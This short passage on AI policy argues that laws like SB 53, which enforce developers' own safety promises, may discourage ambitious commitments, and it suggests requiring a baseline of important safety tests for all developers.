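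Laws that enforce a company's own promises can also discourage companies from making ambitious promises. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises two and runs both. Under a law like SB 53, the first may owe a fine while the second has complied, even though the first was far more careful. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring every developer to run the most important tests. Companies could still compete by running additional tests.
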